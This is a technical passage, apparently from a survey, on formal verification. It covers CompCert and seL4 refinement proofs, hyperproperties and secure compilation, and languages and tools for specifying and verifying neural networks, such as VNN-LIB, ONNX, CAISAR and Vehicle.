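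Register allocation shows what such a proof involves. The program entering this pass can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has few registers. The pass assigns each variable r a location φ(r), and two variables can share a location if the program never needs both at once. Let R(r) be the value of r in the original program and R′(φ(r)) the value in its location in the transformed program. Leroy's simulation relation requires R(r) = R′(φ(r)) only for *live* variables, those whose current value the program may still read. Requiring it for every variable would forbid sharing. If the program uses t₁ to compute t₂ and never reads t₁ again, t₂ can overwrite t₁'s register, and the equation then fails for t₁. With Leroy's relation, the proof is a routine check of each kind of instruction, and the conditions it needs are exactly the textbook rules for when variables may share a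 register.

Choosing where to store a program's variables is a graph-colouring problem, and good methods for solving it are hard to prove correct. Leroy let an unverified program choose the locations and proved that a small checker rejects any unsafe choice. Compilation stops if the check fails, so the compiled code has the same guarantee as if the search itself had been verified.

### Preservation for every program and specification

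Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, considers a weaker requirement, under which the compiled program only has to satisfy the specification of a particular application. If the specification is "print a prime number" and the source program prints 7, the compiled program may print 11. This gives the compiler more freedom to optimise, but changing the specification can mean redoing the proof. Compiler writers also do not know which programs their compiler will compile or what its users will need to prove.

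Full preservation avoids this because refinement carries over every property of single traces, so one proof covers every such specification, including those nobody has written yet. Compilers with this guarantee have the relation between S and S′ that AI developers would need when they retrain or otherwise change their systems.

CompCert's theorem covers inputs and outputs but not running time, so compiled code may still leak secrets through its timing. The theorem also guarantees nothing about a source program that can go wrong, for example by dividing by zero. If the program never uses the result, CompCert may delete the division, and the compiled program will not crash where the original would have. The programmer must separately prove that the source program is safe.

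Leroy lists what people still had to trust: the formal meanings of C and PowerPC code, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the software that turned the Rocq code into an executable compiler, and Rocq itself. CakeML, a later verified compiler for an ML-family language, removes most of the need to trust the software that builds it. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside a theorem prover, which produced a machine-code compiler and a proof that it is correct.

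### Random programs against compilers

A proof can rest on false assumptions, so independent tests are valuable. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This comparison works only if each program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith had to avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard.

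Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. CompCert compiled a function that compares −1 with the result of a logical test so that it returned 0 instead of 1. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end. Two more came from the formal model of PowerPC, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler caught the resulting errors.

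Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle passes, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. After Leroy extended the proof to more of the front end, they tested the development version for about six CPU-years and found no wrong-code bugs. These results are strong evidence that the proved passes are correct, but they do not cover floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, which their test generator, Csmith, did not produce.

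### Hired attackers against aircraft

DARPA, the US military research agency, tested seL4 against professional attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the attackers first tried to break into a set of ordinary vehicles. They connected to a quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator and took control of it. Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software with tools that rule out common memory errors, and proved that it would drop any message without valid credentials. The attackers had six weeks and all the source code, but failed to break in.

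That version did not use seL4. In the next phase, seL4 divided the mission computer into two partitions, one for critical code and one for Linux and a camera application. This time the attackers started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

DARPA's *HACMS* case study describes the same approach applied to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that the attackers had taken over completely before the rebuild. The researchers repeated the partition test in flight, and the two pilots on board noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. Gernot (2021) reports on the seL4 mailing list that visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON also failed to break into the quadcopter.

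The rules excluded physical attacks and assumed correct hardware. The engineers also changed much more than the kernel, so proof alone cannot explain the first result. The partition test is more informative because the attackers began inside the system and had to get past the barrier that the seL4 team had verified.

### The cost of proofs and of changing them

Klein and colleagues recorded their effort in unusual detail. The figures below are in person-years, and all of the work came from human experts:

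| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| First refinement | 8 |
| Second refinement | 3 |
| Proof that programs cannot change what they have no right to change | 0.6 |
| Proof of confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |

Proving the C code correct took about nine times as much effort as building the kernel. The team expected that a similar project could reuse the tools and finish both in eight person-years. Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 for a certification level that offers less assurance. Security properties took little extra work to prove where refinement could carry them down from the abstract specification. Confidentiality took much more because refinement does not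 preserve it without extra conditions.

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, 76 per cent of them proof. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler's correctness is easy to state, whereas a kernel's takes thousands of lines. A compiler also has separate passes, each with its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. The loss of speed was modest in both cases. Code compiled with CompCert ran 12 per cent slower than code compiled with GCC at its second optimisation level, and seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message, compared with 206 in a similar unverified kernel.

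The proof effort for a later change depends more on how many invariants it affects than on how many lines it changes. In Klein and colleagues' first account, a new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and memory address spaces took one and a half to two person-years of new proof. A third change, single-use reply capabilities, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about one person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. It made the kernel create and delete capabilities in places where earlier proofs had assumed it would not, so several invariants no longer held.

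By 2014 the original 200,000 lines of proof had grown to 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. The team reruns the proofs automatically after every change to the code, and the failures show which parts need repair. A small optimisation took one day to write and two or three days to verify. The proofs occasionally saved work, as when an invariant showed that a patch of about 20 lines needed only one. Moving to another processor also requires new proofs. In March 2026 Heiser still listed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors as unfinished, with completion expected by mid-year.

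CompCert's users avoid most of this. When they change their program or its specification, they have to prove that the source program meets the specification, but the compiler's theorem already covers the step to machine code. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbus uses CompCert for aircraft control systems.

### AI and the seL4 proofs

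AI is starting to automate the search for such proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes the next step of an Isabelle proof. Conventional tools repair steps that Isabelle rejects, rank the partial proofs and prove small goals. The system proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

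This is a large share of a proof that once took a team of experts years. But the benchmark supplies the statements to prove, whereas the original team had to discover the invariants and correct those that turned out to be false. The benchmark also doesn't show how well AI would repair the proofs after a change like the one to reply capabilities. Brun and colleagues treat maintaining AI-generated software and proofs as a separate research problem.

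Proofs also need exact definitions of the languages involved, which easier proof search does not provide. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue in *Escaping the Quicksand* that full proof is still infeasible in normal practice, partly because usable formal descriptions of C, Rust and processors are incomplete or hard to combine. GCC is itself inconsistent, since one part assumes that a pointer's origin matters while another treats pointers as plain integers.

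### Why these proofs were possible

The seL4 and CompCert projects both chose languages they could define precisely. The seL4 programmers avoided several common features of C, including function pointers and *goto* statements, so that every remaining construct had an exact definition. CompCert's description of its source language takes only 1,100 lines.

Both projects also had specifications that people could state and that changed slowly. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, calls compilers "complicated programs with a simple specification". seL4's specification is much longer, but it covers only the kernel's own data and the requests it receives. Neither project had to define harm to a person or predict what a driver would do.

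Finally, each compiler pass is designed to change a program's form while preserving its behaviour, and its designers can explain why every rewrite is safe. The proof formalizes that explanation. Exporting a neural network to a run-time format is meant to be a step of this kind. Retraining also follows a known algorithm, but its purpose is to change behaviour, and knowing the algorithm gives no reason to expect any particular property to survive.

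A proved kernel can help to contain a neural network. seL4's theorems hold whatever user programs do within their permissions, so they also hold when one of those programs is a learned model. The kernel can stop the model from reaching memory or devices it has no permission to use. But if the model has permission to steer a helicopter, seL4 cannot prevent it from steering badly.

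## Which properties survive a development step

In the seL4 project, refinement preserved integrity (programs cannot change what they have no right to change) down to the C code. Confidentiality needed extra conditions because it depends on which other traces the system could have produced, whereas an observer can judge integrity from one trace at a time.

### Properties of single traces

A *trace property* is a set P of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces belong to P. Refinement preserves trace properties because if an abstract system A satisfies P and C refines A, then Traces(C) ⊆ Traces(A) ⊆ P.

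*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) exactly defines the two basic types of trace property. P is a *safety* property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a trace in P. In the car park, once n reaches 301, nothing that happens later undoes the violation. P is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning can be extended to a trace in P. "Every waiting driver eventually gets in" is a liveness property because, however long a driver has waited, the gate may still open.

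Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "The program finishes with the right answer" means that it never finishes with a wrong answer, which is safety, and that it finishes, which is liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of traces whose every finite beginning can be continued into P. S is a safety property that contains P. Let L contain every trace except those in S but not in P, so that the traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into L. If some continuation lies in P, it also lies in L. If none does, every continuation lies outside S, and so in L.

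The preservation law also covers liveness if the traces are complete runs. But engineers usually prove refinement with a simulation relation, which matches one transition at a time and so shows only that every finite stretch of C's behaviour is possible in A. A system that does nothing passes this test, like the controller that kept every car off the bridge. Lamport's *Liveness* gives a similar example, in which two processes must never be in a critical section of code at the same time, and an algorithm that never lets either of them in meets the requirement. Event-B and TLA+ therefore have separate conditions for progress. Safety requirements for AI have the same gap, since a chatbot that refuses every request satisfies a requirement never to explain how to build a weapon.

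### The refinement paradox

Some requirements apply to a system's whole set of traces. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that the mean response time over all runs must be below one second. This is not a trace property, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are. Requiring the mean response time within each run to be below one second would be a trace property. The paper defines a hyperproperty H as a set of permitted *sets* of traces. A system satisfies H if its set of traces is a member of H.

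Hyperproperties matter for refinement because of secrets. Suppose a system holds a secret bit h and publishes one bit. The abstract model may publish 0 or 1, whatever h is. If each trace is a pair of the secret and the output, then

Traces(A) = {(0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1)}.

Someone who sees the output 1 cannot tell what h is, because both (0, 1) and (1, 1) are possible. Now a programmer has to settle the free choice somehow and writes a program that always publishes h:

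Traces(C) = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}.

This is a subset of the abstract traces, so C refines A and keeps all its trace properties, but its output now equals the secret. A allowed both remaining traces, but refinement removed the trace (0, 1), which had protected the secret by making the output 1 possible when h was 0.

Clarkson and Schneider identify the hyperproperties that refinement preserves as those that are *closed under subsets*, meaning that if a set of traces satisfies the hyperproperty, so does every subset of it. Every trace property is closed under subsets. *Observational determinism* requires any two runs that initially look the same to the public to keep looking the same. It is also closed under subsets, because removing traces cannot create a new pair that violates it. The abstract model above fails observational determinism because it can publish either bit when h = 0. A developer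 who insists on it would therefore reject the model before refining it.

*Generalised noninterference* is more permissive. For any two traces, it requires a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. The abstract model satisfies it, but the program does not, because it contains (0, 0) and (1, 1) but no longer contains (0, 1). In general, a property that requires certain traces to *exist* may fail whenever a development step removes traces.

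Which definition is better depends on the system. Observational determinism survives refinement but rules out harmless visible variation, such as that caused by a scheduler that picks the next task without regard to secrets. Generalised noninterference allows such variation, but engineers must check it again after each step or restrict how later steps may settle the choices left open.

### Checking pairs of runs with self-composition

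Observational determinism is a property of pairs of runs, but most verification tools handle properties of single runs. *Self-composition* lets these tools check it by combining the program with a copy of itself, so that one run of the combined program contains two runs of the original.

Take a program with a public input x and a secret s, whose only visible result is *out*:

- y := x + s
- out := y − s

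The copy uses x′, s′, y′ and out′. The program keeps s secret if out = out′ whenever x = x′, whatever s and s′ are. After the first line of each copy, y − s = x and y′ − s′ = x′. The second line therefore gives out = x and out′ = x′, so out = out′ whenever x = x′. This is an ordinary invariant proof over two sets of variables.

Clarkson and Schneider generalise the method to *k-safety* hyperproperties, for which every violation shows up in at most k finite beginnings of traces. They prove that a system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of the system, running side by side, satisfy a corresponding safety property. For example, a system might split a password into k shares, all needed to reconstruct it, and output one share per run. A violation consists of k runs that together reveal every share, so k copies are enough to check for it.

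All k-safety hyperproperties are closed under subsets, so refinement preserves them. The requirement that a system keep its secret for *every* possible k is also closed under subsets, but no fixed number of copies can check it. In *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, Lamport and Schneider (2021) extended self-composition to a larger class that includes the security conditions they had seen expressed as hyperproperties. They applied the method to high-level designs of industrial systems.

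### What secure compilation had to add

CompCert's theorem does not cover how long a program takes or which parts of memory it uses, and attackers can measure both. Cryptographers defend against this with *constant-time* programming, which requires any two runs with the same public inputs to take the same branches and access the same memory addresses in the same order, even if their secrets differ. Despite the name, the definition does not include running time itself.

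Compilers often undo this work. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found that compilers had introduced such leaks into 5 of 8 cryptographic libraries, including one whose source code had been formally proved free of them. Typically, the compilers made a loop exit early once the result was known or replaced bitwise arithmetic with a branch.

A compiler that has been proved correct can still introduce branches that leak information. *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2020) reports that CompCert 3.4 added branches that were not in the source program. Intel-type processors had no instruction to convert an unsigned 32-bit integer to a floating-point number, so CompCert inserted a test of whether the integer was below 2³¹. An attacker who can tell which branch ran learns the top bit of the number. This did not contradict CompCert's theorem, because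 the outputs were correct.

Constant time compares pairs of runs, so it would survive the removal of traces. But when traces include branches and memory addresses, compilation also creates observations that no run of the source program contained. Barthe and colleagues therefore recorded each run's branches and addresses in a *leakage trace* and related the compiled program's leakage to the source program's. If the compiled program's leakage depends only on the source program's leakage and not on the secrets, then two source runs with equal leakage still have equal leakage after compilation.

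They replaced the added branches with conditional moves, instructions that select one of two values without branching, and proved 17 of CompCert's 20 passes. Six passes left the leakage unchanged, and five only deleted parts of it, for example by keeping a value in a register instead of reading it from memory again. Another five changed it in ways they could describe exactly, such as giving a variable a new address. Only the remaining pass, which may swap the two arms of a test, required comparing two source runs directly with two compiled runs. The work took half a person-year, enlarged CompCert's formal development by 14 per cent and slowed the compiled code by an average of 1.45 per cent. These figures are small, but the work depended on reusing a correctness proof that had taken years.

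Barthe and colleagues assumed deterministic languages, which avoids the refinement paradox. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) drops that assumption. Its source language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as where in memory to put a temporary buffer. A compiler that chose the address based on a password would correctly refine the source program but leak the password.

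For a program that reads a username u and a passphrase s, their basic specification requires a single function f such that the leakage equals f(u) in every run. This avoids comparing runs. The function must be fixed before s is known, because otherwise it could just return s. They model the compiler's choices as answers from a function they call an oracle, and each program's specification can state which choices may depend on secrets. They proved that compilation from a C-like language to RISC-V machine code preserves these specifications, but only for programs that finish.

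Modern processors also predict which way a branch will go and run instructions based on that prediction, which can leak secrets even from constant-time code. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small proof-of-concept compiler preserves protection against such leaks.

A second gap in ordinary compiler correctness is that it doesn't protect a program from the code linked to it. A verified cryptographic library may run inside a web browser with millions of lines of unverified C, and an attacker who takes over the browser can read the library's keys from memory. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) says that a program satisfies a property *robustly* if the property holds whatever code is linked to the program, and examines what a compiler must do to preserve robust satisfaction.

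The condition for preserving trace properties resembles ordinary refinement. If a compiled program and some hostile machine code can together produce a trace t, then some hostile code in the source language must make the source program produce t as well. The compiler and the system around it have to stop outside code from corrupting the program's data, but not from reading it.

A compiler can robustly preserve all trace properties and still leak secrets. Abate and colleagues show this with a toy compiler whose compiled programs let outside code read private variables. The compiler robustly preserves all trace properties because, for any single attack, hostile source code could have guessed the secret correctly. But if the same attacker reads two different secrets in two runs, no single piece of source code could have guessed both. To preserve secrecy, the compiler must ensure that the same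 source-level attacker could produce both runs.

They also show that preserving every hyperproperty would require the compiled program to have exactly the same set of traces as the source program. A compiler could not even replace a scheduler that can run tasks in any order with one that follows a fixed order. This would rule out most uses of refinement, so a developer has to decide which hyperproperties matter.

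### Sorting requirements for AI

The same test applies to neural networks if we treat each input x and its output f(x) as a one-step trace. The abstract system is a specification that may allow several outputs for one input, and a network refines it if it gives only allowed outputs. In lecture slides on specifications for AI, Seshia sorts properties along several dimensions, including trace properties versus hyperproperties and yes-or-no versus quantitative requirements. Both distinctions affect whether refinement preserves a requirement.

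| Requirement | Typical form | Does ordinary refinement preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every image within distance ε of this stop sign gets the label "stop" | Yes, because each input can be judged alone |
| Robustness everywhere | Any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ | Yes, because removing traces creates no new pairs |
| Monotonicity | A higher income never lowers a credit score, other things being equal | Yes, for the same reason |
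| Individual fairness | Two applicants who differ only in sex or race get nearly the same score | Yes, for the same reason |
| Group fairness as a rate | Approval rates for two groups differ by at most 5 percentage points | No, because removing traces can change the rates |
| Privacy | Outputs do not reveal personal data | Only in strict forms that forbid visible free choice |
| Bound on the probability of harm | The chance of a collision is at most one in a million | No, because trace inclusion ignores probabilities |

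*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines local robustness around an input x̂ as ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε. This is a trace property if the right output for x̂ is fixed in advance. If the network's own output for x̂ is used instead, the requirement compares two runs, but it is still closed under subsets.

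Checking fairness between individuals always takes two runs of the network. *CertiFair* (2022) therefore joins two copies of the network into a *product network*, which standard verifiers can check. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies the same technique, called self-composition, to global robustness, using the function that maps a pair of inputs (x, x′) to the pair of outputs (f(x), f(x′)). *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) formalises monotonicity as a hyperproperty, a property that relates multiple runs. The drawback of self-composition is that the verifier has to analyse a network twice as large.

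Robustness everywhere also needs a sensible definition, because an image classifier must change its answer somewhere, and two images on either side of that boundary can be almost identical. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker version that allows the label to change near the boundary. If the network's output includes its confidence, this version still compares pairs of inputs, and refinement still preserves it.

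Refinement preserves these properties because they are closed under subsets, but, as with secrets, an abstract model can satisfy them only if it leaves little open for later development steps. A model that allows two different credit scores for the same applicant violates exact monotonicity, because the applicant's income is the same in both cases and so neither score may be higher than the other. For robustness everywhere, the scores allowed for one input can differ by at most δ, since every input is at distance zero from itself.

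Group fairness can be lost in much the same way as secrecy. Suppose a lender's specification approves 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, rejects 30 and leaves 20 borderline cases open. If a coin toss decides the borderline cases, the expected approval rate is 60 per cent in both groups. But a program could approve all the borderline cases from one group and reject all those from the other. It would make only permitted decisions, yet the approval rates would be 70 and 50 per cent. An auditor would have to look at all the decisions together to find this disparity, because each one is defensible on its own.

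Whether refinement preserves privacy depends on how privacy is defined. Refinement preserves observational determinism but not generalised noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider also define *probabilistic noninterference*, which requires each sequence of public events to be equally likely whatever the secrets are. Differential privacy, a standard requirement for publishing results from personal data, is looser and allows adding or removing one person's record to change the probability of any result slightly. Both rely on randomness that ordinary refinement can remove. If a hospital's design adds a random number between −10 and 10 to the patient count it publishes for each diagnosis, a program that always adds 0 refines that design, because every figure it publishes was already possible. But someone who knows all the other patients' diagnoses can now work out the last one's.

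A bound on the probability of harm does not survive refinement by trace inclusion, for a similar reason. Suppose a model of a driverless car brakes too late with probability one in a million. A car that *always* brakes too late produces only traces that the model allows, so it passes the trace inclusion check. For such requirements, refinement must account for probabilities. A model can instead allow a set of probability distributions, as the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues do. If the bound holds for every distribution in the set, it also holds for every subset, just as a trace property does for sets of traces.

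### Steps that add new behaviour

Even the four requirements marked "yes" survive only if the development step is a refinement, and most changes to a trained network are not refinements. An ordinary network gives exactly one output for each input. If a new network f′ refines an old network f, every pair (x, f′(x)) must be one of f's input-output pairs, so f′(x) = f(x) for every x. A retrained network therefore refines its predecessor only if it behaves identically, and retraining is usually meant to change behavior.

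Steps meant to leave behaviour unchanged have the same problem. Storing a network's numbers with fewer digits changes many of its outputs slightly. Cordeiro and colleagues note that even without such a step, verifiers may analyse a network using exact real numbers while the running version uses rounded ones, so the proof applies to a different function from the one that runs.

Small changes in a network's outputs can break monotonicity. Suppose a network gives a credit score of 0.70 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and to an otherwise identical one who earns £31,000. If rounding moves the scores to 0.71 and 0.69, each has changed by only 0.01, but the network is no longer monotonic in income. Robustness has a built-in tolerance, δ, so it may survive if the old network satisfied it by a large enough margin. To show that it does, engineers need a bound on how much the outputs can change, much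 as Barthe and colleagues needed an exact account of how each compiler pass changed the leakage.

Developers can instead compare both networks with a common specification that allows a range of outputs. Anything proved about the specification holds for each network that refines it, but developers must still prove that the new network refines it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) write in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that verification of systems that keep learning must either allow for future changes in advance or continue as the system changes.

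## Languages for stating what a neural network must do

Someone has to write a common specification before developers can check retrained networks against it. The car park's operator could state the requirement as n ≤ 300. But nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pixel grids that show a pedestrian, so engineers train a network on labelled photographs instead of programming the rule. Such a network has no full functional specification, meaning one that gives the correct output for every input, but engineers can still state partial requirements.

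### Partial requirements

Local robustness can be stated without defining a pedestrian. Given a photograph x̂, it requires that for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. If distance means the largest difference in any pixel, ε = 0.01 lets every pixel change by up to 1 per cent of full brightness. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn this property from data alone, because the formula covers images that are not in the data. But the formula leaves out most of the images that matter. If the pedestrian stands one step further to the left, many pixels change by far more than 1 per cent, and the formula no longer applies.

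Engineers can require more of networks that process measurements. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the oldest benchmark for network verifiers. Its networks take five measurements, including the distance to an intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The benchmark has ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. If R is the set of measurements that fit this description, with an interval for each measurement, the property is:

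for every x in R, advice(f(x)) ≠ clear of conflict.

An aviation expert can judge whether this rule is sensible. But a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it, and even all ten properties together do not specify the right advice for every encounter.

### Four faults in VNN-LIB

Engineers usually give a network verifier the trained network in ONNX format and the requirement in VNN-LIB, the standard query language. Both examples above have the form "if P(x), then Q(f(x))". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. If none exists, the property holds. A VNN-LIB query describes the counterexample, so the writer has to negate the requirement first. For Property 3, the query describes measurements in R that lead the network to advise clear of conflict.

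In January 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues criticised VNN-LIB for lacking expressivity, conciseness, rigour and links to datasets. Version 2.0 came out that December (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out its theory.

Version 2.0 is much more expressive than version 1.0, which could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, engineers had to merge them into a single file, so they verified a different file from the ones they deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks in a query, several inputs and outputs for each, and constraints on values inside a network. A query can declare that two networks are identical copies, which helps with properties that compare two runs, such as monotonicity. It can also declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights,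 as an old network and its retrained successor often do. The verifier can then reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. But the language still has no quantifiers, so someone has to negate each requirement.

Conciseness has improved less. The robustness formula takes one line, but Cordeiro and colleagues found that the VNN-LIB 1.0 version for a small image took a couple of thousand lines. Version 2.0 has variables for whole arrays, but each constraint must refer to a single element, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels still needs 784 lower and 784 upper bounds.

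Version 1.0 also lacked a formal syntax and semantics. Verifiers implemented incompatible variants, and nobody could prove that a tool interpreted queries correctly. Version 2.0 defines the syntax, types and meaning of every query, and Roy and colleagues formalised these definitions in the theorem prover Agda. An author who lets the verifier treat rounded numbers as exact must now declare this in the query. The definition is complete except for the networks, because ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore listed what a network format must supply, above all the exact mathematical function each file represents.

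Version 2.0 does not fix the fourth fault. A robustness specification may cover thousands of labelled images, but a query cannot refer to a dataset, so another tool has to write the images into the queries.

Roy and colleagues reported that several leading verifier teams had committed to version 2.0 and that the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, would use it. The standard lets a verifier declare support for only part of the language, such as queries about one network, so engineers may be able to state a requirement that no available tool can check.

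### The meaning of an ONNX file

Convolution is the basic operation of many image networks. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation defined it in one sentence, which said only that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes an output. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) also notes that the definitions of ONNX operators sometimes lack critical details. As with differences in rounding, if a verifier and the software that runs the network fill in these details differently, the proof does not cover the running network.

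A working group called Safe ONNX, or SONNX, has been writing exact definitions for a restricted version of ONNX since 2024. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French research organisation CEA, according to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*. Jenn's talk *SONNX* gives the aim as preserving a trained model's intended meaning when the model is turned into executable code.

The group uses refinement. The code collection *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes each operator it covers in words, formulas and examples. It then gives an abstract specification in Why3, a platform for program verification, and a concrete implementation with a proof that it refines the specification. A tool extracts C code from the implementation. Critical Software reports similar work on how the operators of a whole network fit together, in which the abstract version leaves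 some execution choices open and the implementation fixes them.

The seL4 team proved its kernel in much the same way. The method also seems well suited to the arithmetic inside a network. These proofs can show that the C code computes the network's function, but not that the function recognises pedestrians.

The work is also far from complete. The collection covers only some of ONNX's 193 operators, and in May 2026 Roy and colleagues noted that the group had announced no release date for its profile. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the approach promising but says its practical use depends on qualified tools for importing and exporting models and generating code. The engineers on that project used standard ONNX, modelled the algorithm again in an industrial design tool, and copied the network's parameters across with a Python script.

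### What goes into CAISAR and Vehicle, and what comes out

Two research tools generate the low-level queries from specifications written in a richer language. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from CEA that connects to many verifiers. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a language that also covers training and theorem proving.

| | CAISAR | Vehicle |
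|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A specification in Why3's language; one or more trained models; datasets | A specification in Vehicle's own language; one or more networks; datasets |
| What comes out | Queries for nine verification tools, and their answers | A loss function for training; queries for the verifier Marabou, and its answers; code for a theorem prover |

Both languages have quantifiers and can refer to a dataset by name, so a robustness specification for a whole collection of images fits on a page.

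CAISAR gets round the limits of existing verifiers by moving part of the specification into the network. Suppose the requirement is

g(f(x₁), x₁ + ε) + f(x₀) > 0,

where the network g receives the output of the network f. VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express this. CAISAR therefore builds a single larger network that computes the whole left-hand side, and the verifier only has to prove that its output is always positive. The verifiers themselves need no changes, but they may not cope with the result. When Alberti and colleagues asked whether the outputs of two networks could ever differ by more than 0.125, every verifier ran out of time. A developer might well want to ask this after compressing a network.

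The main example for Vehicle is a network that steers a car along a road six metres wide in a cross-wind. It receives the current sensor reading, c, and the previous one, p, both in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change in sideways velocity, s. The specification is:

for every c and p between −3.25 and 3.25, |s + 2c − p| < 1.25.

Vehicle turns this statement into a loss function, queries for Marabou, and Agda code that a proof about the whole car can use. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added support for Rocq, Isabelle and the industrial prover Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. The last inequality limits the choice of verifier because it mixes inputs and outputs. In an earlier paper also called *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) chose Marabou because verifiers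 that track how whole regions of inputs map to regions of outputs could not handle such conditions.

Large networks do not fit inside a theorem prover, so the Agda code treats the network as an unknown function that satisfies the specification. Agda relies on Vehicle's record of the verification, so the proof depends on both Vehicle and Marabou being correct. The record includes a hash of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and the Agda proof fails until Vehicle has verified the new version. Developers can keep the specification and the rest of the proof.

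### The embedding gap

The steering requirement is in metres, but the network receives numbers between 0 and 1, because networks learn better from inputs on a standard scale. The *embedding function* e(x) = (x + 4)/8 converts metres to this scale. A verifier checks the network f by itself, but the requirement applies to e and f combined. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect such requirements to properties of f alone the *embedding gap*. If an engineer copied the limits −3.25 and 3.25 straight into the query, it would cover cars from 30 metres on one side of the road's centre to 22 metres on the other.

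Vehicle closes this gap by making the embedding function part of the specification. It converts the limits to 0.09375 and 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the numbers the network receives, then c = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4, so

s + 2c − p = s + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

The requirement fails if this is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. Vehicle therefore gives Marabou two queries, each with both inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625:

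- s + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25
- s + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

If neither has a solution, the requirement in metres holds. If Marabou finds a counterexample with x₀ = 0.75, Vehicle translates it back into a current reading of 2 metres. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle rejects specifications that produce nonlinear ones. It also rejects specifications of the form "for every x there is a y".

Cordeiro and colleagues credited only Vehicle with closing the embedding gap, but Alberti and colleagues have since done it in CAISAR by adding the conversion between original and rescaled values to the network as extra operations. Property 1 of ACAS Xu can therefore be written in its original units. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be below 1,500 if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet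 per second or more. The usual benchmark files contain only rescaled versions of these numbers, which an aviation expert would not recognise.

The extra operations made the clearer specification harder for the verifiers to check. One of them, PyRAT, proved six of the ten ACAS Xu properties in the rescaled form but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none, so errors in the tools were another source of doubt.

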